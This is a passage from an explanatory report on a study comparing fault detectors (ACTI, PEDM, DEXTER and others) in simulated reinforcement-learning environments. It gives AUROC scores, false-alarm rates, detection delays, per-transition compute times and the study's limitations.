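ACTI's AUROC was 0.909, and the version without actions scored 0.908. PEDM scored 0.805, below the time-series features at 0.879. ACTI's lead of 0.104 over PEDM is its largest in any environment and accounts for about two-fifths of its average lead over PEDM. It comes from a single set of random weights, so a different set could change the result.

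A further test in Breakout examined whether faults moved the contrast in one direction, as expected if they consistently made transitions less reversible. The contrast had an AUROC of 0.491 when used directly and 0.548 with its sign reversed. Its distance from its normal value in either direction had an AUROC of 0.922. Faults evidently moved the contrast both ways, so ACTI works as a general test for unusual transitions. Mittag and colleagues do not claim that it measures irreversibility in the physical sense.

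### False alarms and speed

PEDM and ACTI were among the eight detectors whose scores drifted significantly on clean episodes, even though ACTI calibrates its scores at each time step to remove drift. The single forward model and the version of ACTI without actions showed no significant drift.

Mittag and colleagues also checked that a real signal remained under matched-time evaluation. They divided each altered run and its clean twin into blocks of 25 steps and swapped the labels "clean" and "altered" at random in each block. All fifteen detectors separated the correctly labelled runs better than chance, including one with an AUROC of only 0.630.

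At the threshold that catches 95% of altered steps, ACTI flagged 12.8% of clean steps, compared with 22.0% for PEDM, 24.0% for the single model and 34.5% for disagreement. ACTI's average delay was 11.1 steps and PEDM's was 12.5, with false alarms on about 5% of clean steps for both. The difference in delay was not significant.

ACTI is much faster to compute. These are the median times across the six environments:

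| Detector | Microseconds per transition |
|---|---|
| Single forward model | 0.6 |
| ACTI | 1.7 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 2.9 |
| PEDM | 222 |
| DEXTER | 18,439 |

PEDM's larger networks and its many samples per transition are likely the main reasons it takes so long to run. Using several networks can't account for most of the time, because the disagreement detector also uses several and takes only 2.9 microseconds.

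Whether the difference matters depends on the machine. A controller that acts 50 times a second has 20,000 microseconds per step. PEDM would use about 1% of that time and DEXTER over 90%. The timings come from scoring whole recorded episodes at once, so scoring one step at a time could take longer.

### Who has checked the results

The same three researchers designed ACTI and the benchmark and ran the competing detectors. No independent replication appears to have been published. The researchers' precautions, especially choosing the severities before running any detector, reduce the risk of bias. They also reported that their central idea brought no measurable gain. Some of their decisions still favour ACTI, such as applying the calibration and averaging only to its family of detectors.

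Mittag and colleagues say they are releasing the code, trained policies and full results, so another group could test PEDM with the same processing. They warn that future detectors may overfit to the published faults, and recommend testing them on kinds of fault their designers have not seen. All six environments are simulations, and the study includes no combined faults or real hardware failures.
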